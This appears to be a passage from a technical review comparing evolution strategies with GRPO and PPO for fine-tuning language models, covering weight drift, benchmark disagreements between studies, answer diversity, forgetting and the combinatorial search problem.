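The noise now depends on the number of weights. Most random changes have little to do with the task, but the update still includes them. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, describe the resulting movement as a random walk. If d is the number of weights and T the number of updates, its expected squared length is

α² × d × T / N

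Their experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 30 versions and a step size of 0.00075. The formula predicts a total movement of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 and 1.84 over the same tasks. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore random drift.

Evolution strategies also discard information. If 30 versions of the model each answer 200 problems, they produce 6,000 rewards, but the update uses only the average reward for each version. GRPO can compare 30 answers to each problem separately and learn from every comparison.

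Such a search needed only 30 versions per update for language models with billions of weights, while earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 or more. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Vemula and colleagues that might seem to rule this out, because the complexity of the search grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer versions, probably because many different weight changes can improve a pretrained model on a given task. After 300 updates on school mathematics, using 16 versions instead of 64 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-parameter one. If so many weight changes do help, the number of weights overstates the difficulty of the search, much as the number of possible outputs does.

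### Comparisons with PPO and GRPO

Qiu and colleagues reported that evolution strategies raised accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by an average of 36.4 points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Every method used the same number of evaluations, but the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model and used one set of hyperparameters for evolution strategies.

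Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, didn't reproduce this advantage. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons. Both studies tested two of the same models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
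| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, the two studies got similar results for evolution strategies, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the later study. The original comparison probably underestimated GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, hyperparameters or evaluation could explain the disagreement.

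Hoy and colleagues got better results for evolution strategies with the larger Qwen3 model. After 300 updates, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks tested, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But when the researchers trained the model on the tasks one after another with 300 updates each, it lost much of what it had learned on the earlier tasks. It retained more with 100 updates per task.

The most direct evidence on stability comes from Qiu and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Across four runs, the standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 to 0.008 with evolution strategies and 0.038 to 0.062 with GRPO. Without a strong enough drift penalty, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which never happened with evolution strategies. These results are encouraging, but the answers were only a few words long,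 so the experiment doesn't test the instability that appears in long outputs.

Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and measured the variety of solutions. The first three models in the table trained on school mathematics, and their scores are averages over six varied benchmarks. The last model trained on harder problems, and its scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

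| Starting model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | pass@1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | pass@32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pass@1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pass@32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | pass@1 | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
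| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | pass@32 | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO scored higher with one attempt, but evolution strategies scored higher with 32. Ba and colleagues report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also found evolution strategies better with repeated attempts. But evolution strategies barely changed either score for Qwen2.5-7B, and a method that teaches a model little will also preserve most of the variety in its answers. The Llama model is a better example because evolution strategies improved both of its scores by 1.8 points.

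The two methods may work best together. When the first half of the updates used evolution strategies and the second half used GRPO, the DeepSeek model reached 52.3% with one attempt and 79.2% with 32. This kept most of GRPO's gain in accuracy and gave the best result with 32 attempts.

### Does drifting this far damage the model?

Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but further training kept lowering the HellaSwag score, which ended about 10% below its peak. GRPO caused no such decline. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller loss in general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% over four tasks, though the model became slightly better at following instructions.

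Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes necessarily cause forgetting. Their models' weights also moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO, but the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. When they reset many of the smallest weight changes to zero, accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. They attribute the forgetting in earlier work to overfitting to a small training set. This is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both trained on only 200 examples per task. Until someone tests this by varying only the number of examples, a developer should check unrelated abilities throughout training and stop once performance on the target task no longer improves.

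### Is the combinatorial problem removed or moved?

| Method | What training varies | Largest test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | One of 64 codes for each token | A language model with 8 billion parameters, plus a 2-billion-parameter policy | Learning the codes from 200 billion tokens |
| Internal reinforcement learning | A code that lasts for many steps | Networks of six to eight layers that predict movements | Clean demonstrations of reusable subgoals |
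| Evolution strategies | Every weight, once per altered version | Language models with up to 8 billion parameters | Many evaluations and large random drift |

CoLA makes the search space smaller, but it still grows exponentially because each extra token multiplies the number of possible code sequences by 64. For an output of 256 tokens, there are 64^256, or about 10^462, sequences of codes, compared with about 10^1307 sequences of tokens from Llama's vocabulary.

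Evolution strategies don't assign probabilities to outputs, so the number of possible outputs doesn't enter the update. But if all 30 altered versions of the model fail on every problem, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing, as in a GRPO group without a success. Changing the weights may sometimes find successes that sampling tokens misses. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 0.1% to 14.4% on Countdown, while GRPO reached at most 0.5%. GRPO did much better in the later study of other models, so this result needs repeating with a stronger GRPO baseline.

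Internal reinforcement learning comes closest to removing the problem, because it reduces both the number of decisions and the options for each. But much of the difficulty moves to an earlier stage, where the metacontroller has to learn useful subgoals from demonstrations. If a task needs a step that no demonstration contains, the policy may have no code for it. To find out whether the benefit carries over to text, researchers would need to train a metacontroller on a language model and compare it with GRPO on long problems, counting the training needed to learn the codes.
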